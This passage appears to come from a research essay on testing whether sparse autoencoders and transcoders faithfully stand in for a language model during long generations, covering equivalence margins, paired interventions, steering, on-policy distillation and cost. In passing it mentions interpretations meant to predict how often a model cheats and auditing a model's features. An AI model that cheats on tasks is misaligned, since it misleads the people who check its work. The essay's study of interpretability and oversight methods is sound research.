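The standard error is about 2.14 percentage points, so the interval is −1 ± 1.645 × 2.14, or −4.5 to +2.5 points. The claim fails because the interval extends below −3.

Even if losses and gains had been exactly equal, the interval would have extended about 3.5 points on either side, too wide to meet a 3-point margin. With 23 per cent flips, a researcher needs at least 690 tasks to have any chance of meeting that margin, and about 2,200 to have an 80 per cent chance when the two models are equally accurate. A comparison of two runs of the original, with 8 per cent flips, has a standard error of only 1.3 points and would probably pass with 500 tasks. The interpreted model's equivalence is therefore hard to establish because of the high flip rate as well as the number of tasks.

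The same data would meet a 5-point margin, which shows why the researcher must choose the margin before seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports results for several margins. It compares designs for language models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were at 0.03. The study also included a control with a different kind of router, to show that its measurements could detect a difference. The control had a lower loss than the best of the other designs, with a 90 per cent interval for the difference of 0.025 to 0.041. It would still count as equivalent at the study's widest margin, 0.05.

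A difference can also be real and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) tested each of 12 language models on 900 matched pairs of puzzles in English and Korean. It found a difference between the languages for four models using McNemar tests, but the difference never exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models met a margin of 10 points. Whether 10 points is small enough depends on the claim. It would be far too much for an interpretation meant to predict how often a model cheats.

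All of these paired calculations require the result of each task under each model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, kept 5,000 results for each condition but didn't link them across conditions, which made a paired test impossible. Linking them would have required no extra model runs.

### The same change in both models

An interpretation should also predict what happens when someone alters the model. Suppose a feature appears to represent a failing test. The researcher removes it from the interpreted model, subtracts the same direction from the original's activations, and lets both complete the tasks. If R is the share of sessions in which a model reruns the tests, the quantities to compare are

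effect in the original = R(original, changed) − R(original)

effect in the interpreted model = R(interpreted, changed) − R(interpreted)

Suppose changing the feature lowers the rate of this behaviour from 60 to 30 per cent in the original model and from 50 to 20 per cent in the interpreted model. The rate falls by 30 points in both, so the interpretation is right about the feature's effect on this behaviour. If the rate stayed at 60 per cent in the original, the models would have had similar rates before the change for different reasons. Comparing the effects requires more data than measuring a single rate. With 500 independent sessions in each of the four conditions and rates near one half, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

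Hu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they removed the features behind words such as "wait" from their interpreted model and suppressed them in the original. Most other studies change only one model. Mazur and colleagues altered features of their image generator at every denoising step and judged the finished images, but they used a transcoder only for the MLP that contained the feature. Their judging method would also suit text. Annotators compared a normal and an altered image made from the same random noise, then chose from a fixed list of answers to one question without knowing which change had been made.

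In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested interventions on four language models, using 210 open-ended prompts such as the start of a haiku. If a feature stands for references to Paris, strengthening it should produce more of them. They measured how often such interventions worked and how coherent another language model judged the text to be. Interventions based on interpretations often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt did better overall.

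For SAEs, they decoded the altered features directly into a new activation, so the text reflects both the change and the SAE's reconstruction error. Running the SAE with its features unaltered would separate the two, because any incoherence in that text could not come from changing a feature.

### When one token predicts a longer output

Testing every feature on long rollouts would be slow, so it would help if a single-token measurement could pick out the important ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found that it can help. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. For each feature, they amplified it in the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much this changed

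C = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v), summed over the k most probable next tokens

C is low when the model spreads its probability over several of these tokens and higher when one of them dominates. They ranked features by the size of the change in either direction and used the highest-ranking ones to steer the model towards a concept. To do this, they added the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model wrote up to 128 tokens. A judge model rated each text from 0 to 2 on the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

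| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Best earlier method of selection | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest effect on the next token | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 per cent over the earlier method. The scores in the table give smaller gains of 41, 37 and 13 per cent, so the larger figure probably averages the improvements in some other way, perhaps SAE by SAE. They also tried several groups of high-ranking features and kept the best group for each SAE, so the selection relied partly on steering results and not only on the next token.

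Even so, this is evidence that an effect on one token can predict an effect on a text of 128 tokens. It supports using such measurements to choose features for a longer test, but not as a substitute for that test, since in the agent-memory study the effect on the first token gave the wrong answer about which model depended most on its features. Steering also adds to the original activation without removing it, so the study didn't test whether the SAE could replace that activation.

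### Training an interpretation on its own rollouts

If an interpreted model goes wrong on text that only it writes, one remedy is to train it on that text. For ordinary language models this is called *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, the teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every position of that answer, and training reduces

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from the student

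where D is a divergence between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used this method, with a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for the copy of their pruned model that learned from its own outputs and wrote the best answers.

For an interpretation, the original model would be the teacher and the interpreted model the student. Training would change only the SAEs or transcoders and would keep the penalty that makes them sparse. No published study appears to have done this. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) comes closest. It trains SAEs on text the model generated instead of an external dataset. But the original model generates that text, so the training data doesn't include the situations that an SAE's own errors create.

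The pruned models suggest some practical problems. Early in training, 55 to 75 per cent of the student's outputs ended in loops, where the two models agree and there is almost nothing to learn. The loss was lowest during this phase, so a researcher watching only the loss would have thought training was going well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues therefore shortened the outputs while loops were common and lengthened them as the model recovered. Training took 8.5 hours, compared with 35.9 hours when outputs of up to 8,192 tokens were allowed throughout, and the results stayed within two points.

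Leaving out mathematics or code prompts sharply reduced recovery on the omitted kind of task, so an interpretation trained on its rollouts in chat might still fail in a coding session.

Training on rollouts could also improve an interpretation's behaviour while making it a worse explanation. The transcoders that compensated for one another's errors did so because training rewarded correct predictions, and training on rollouts would reward correct predictions too. Researchers should therefore check afterwards that each transcoder still matches its MLP on clean inputs, and that changes to its features have the same effects as in the original model. They must also use new test tasks, because the interpretation may have learned to perform well only on the old ones.

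### Cost and partial explanations

Generating all this text takes a lot of compute. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens, and a researcher runs the original and interpreted models twice each, and a weakened model once, on each of 500 tasks. That makes 2,500 rollouts, or 25 million tokens. With the 2,200 tasks that a 3-point margin might require, the total is 110 million. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each of their transcoder models on 500 million tokens. Generating a token takes much longer than reading one, and large transcoders slow generation further, so comparing token counts makes the test look less demanding than it is. Still, the compute it needs is not out of proportion to the compute needed to make the interpretation.

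Scores on fixed text can also help decide which interpretations to test in generation. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) compares rules for choosing which positions to fill in a text model that fills in several characters at once. The rules ranked in the same order on fixed text and in free generation, however many characters the model filled in at a time. Fixed-text scores won't always predict the ranking in generation, since some comparisons of distilled and pruned models reversed their order. A sensible compromise is to discard interpretations that do badly on fixed text and generate with several of those that remain.

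Another objection is that many interpretations are not meant to cover a model's whole behaviour. An attribution graph explains one prediction, so it would be unfair to fail it because it can't write a program, and the same is true of a circuit meant only to choose between *is* and *are*. The fuller test applies to broader claims, and its first step should exclude narrower ones. An SAE used only to find features for steering does not need a replacement test, provided that changing those features has the predicted effects on long outputs.

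### The opaque copy

A more basic problem is that an exact copy of the original would pass every test of behaviour and explain nothing. Hu and colleagues' retrained MLPs come close to this, because they matched the reasoning model's top token more often than any of the transcoder versions, but nobody could interpret them. The replacement score has the same weakness, since complete, unpruned MLPs score a perfect 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note.

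Bushnaq and colleagues show that the score can depend heavily on keeping the network's complexity. With every piece of their decomposition active, the loss was 2.72 nats, equivalent to 82.4 per cent of the original's training, but this version is practically the original network written as a long sum. A person might hope to study the version that keeps only the pieces marked as important, about 205 per token out of some 10,000, but its loss was equivalent to 11.8 per cent of the original's training.

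Fidelity needs to be reported along with the size of the explanation, ideally as a curve showing how fidelity changes as more features become active. Counting features fairly is difficult because one feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers. Bushnaq and colleagues compare methods by three counts and say they lack a general measure of how simple a computation is.

Human understanding also needs a separate score. In one common test, a language model sees several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Shabalin and Piotrowski used sort evals, a different measure of how interpretable a feature's activations are, and found that scores depend on which texts a researcher samples. Single neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most, but clearly worse when the sample included weaker activations.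 A readability score also can't replace a test of effects. Across the 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues studied, readability correlated only weakly with steering (a rank correlation of 0.30) and almost not at all with how much an SAE gained from selecting its features (−0.07).

These tests judge features one at a time, whereas an auditor has to reason about many of them together. A more direct test, also a proposal, would give people the interpretation and ask them to predict what the original model will do on new tasks. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only examples of the original's past behaviour. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the interpretation has not yet helped anyone understand the model, however closely its rollouts match the original's.
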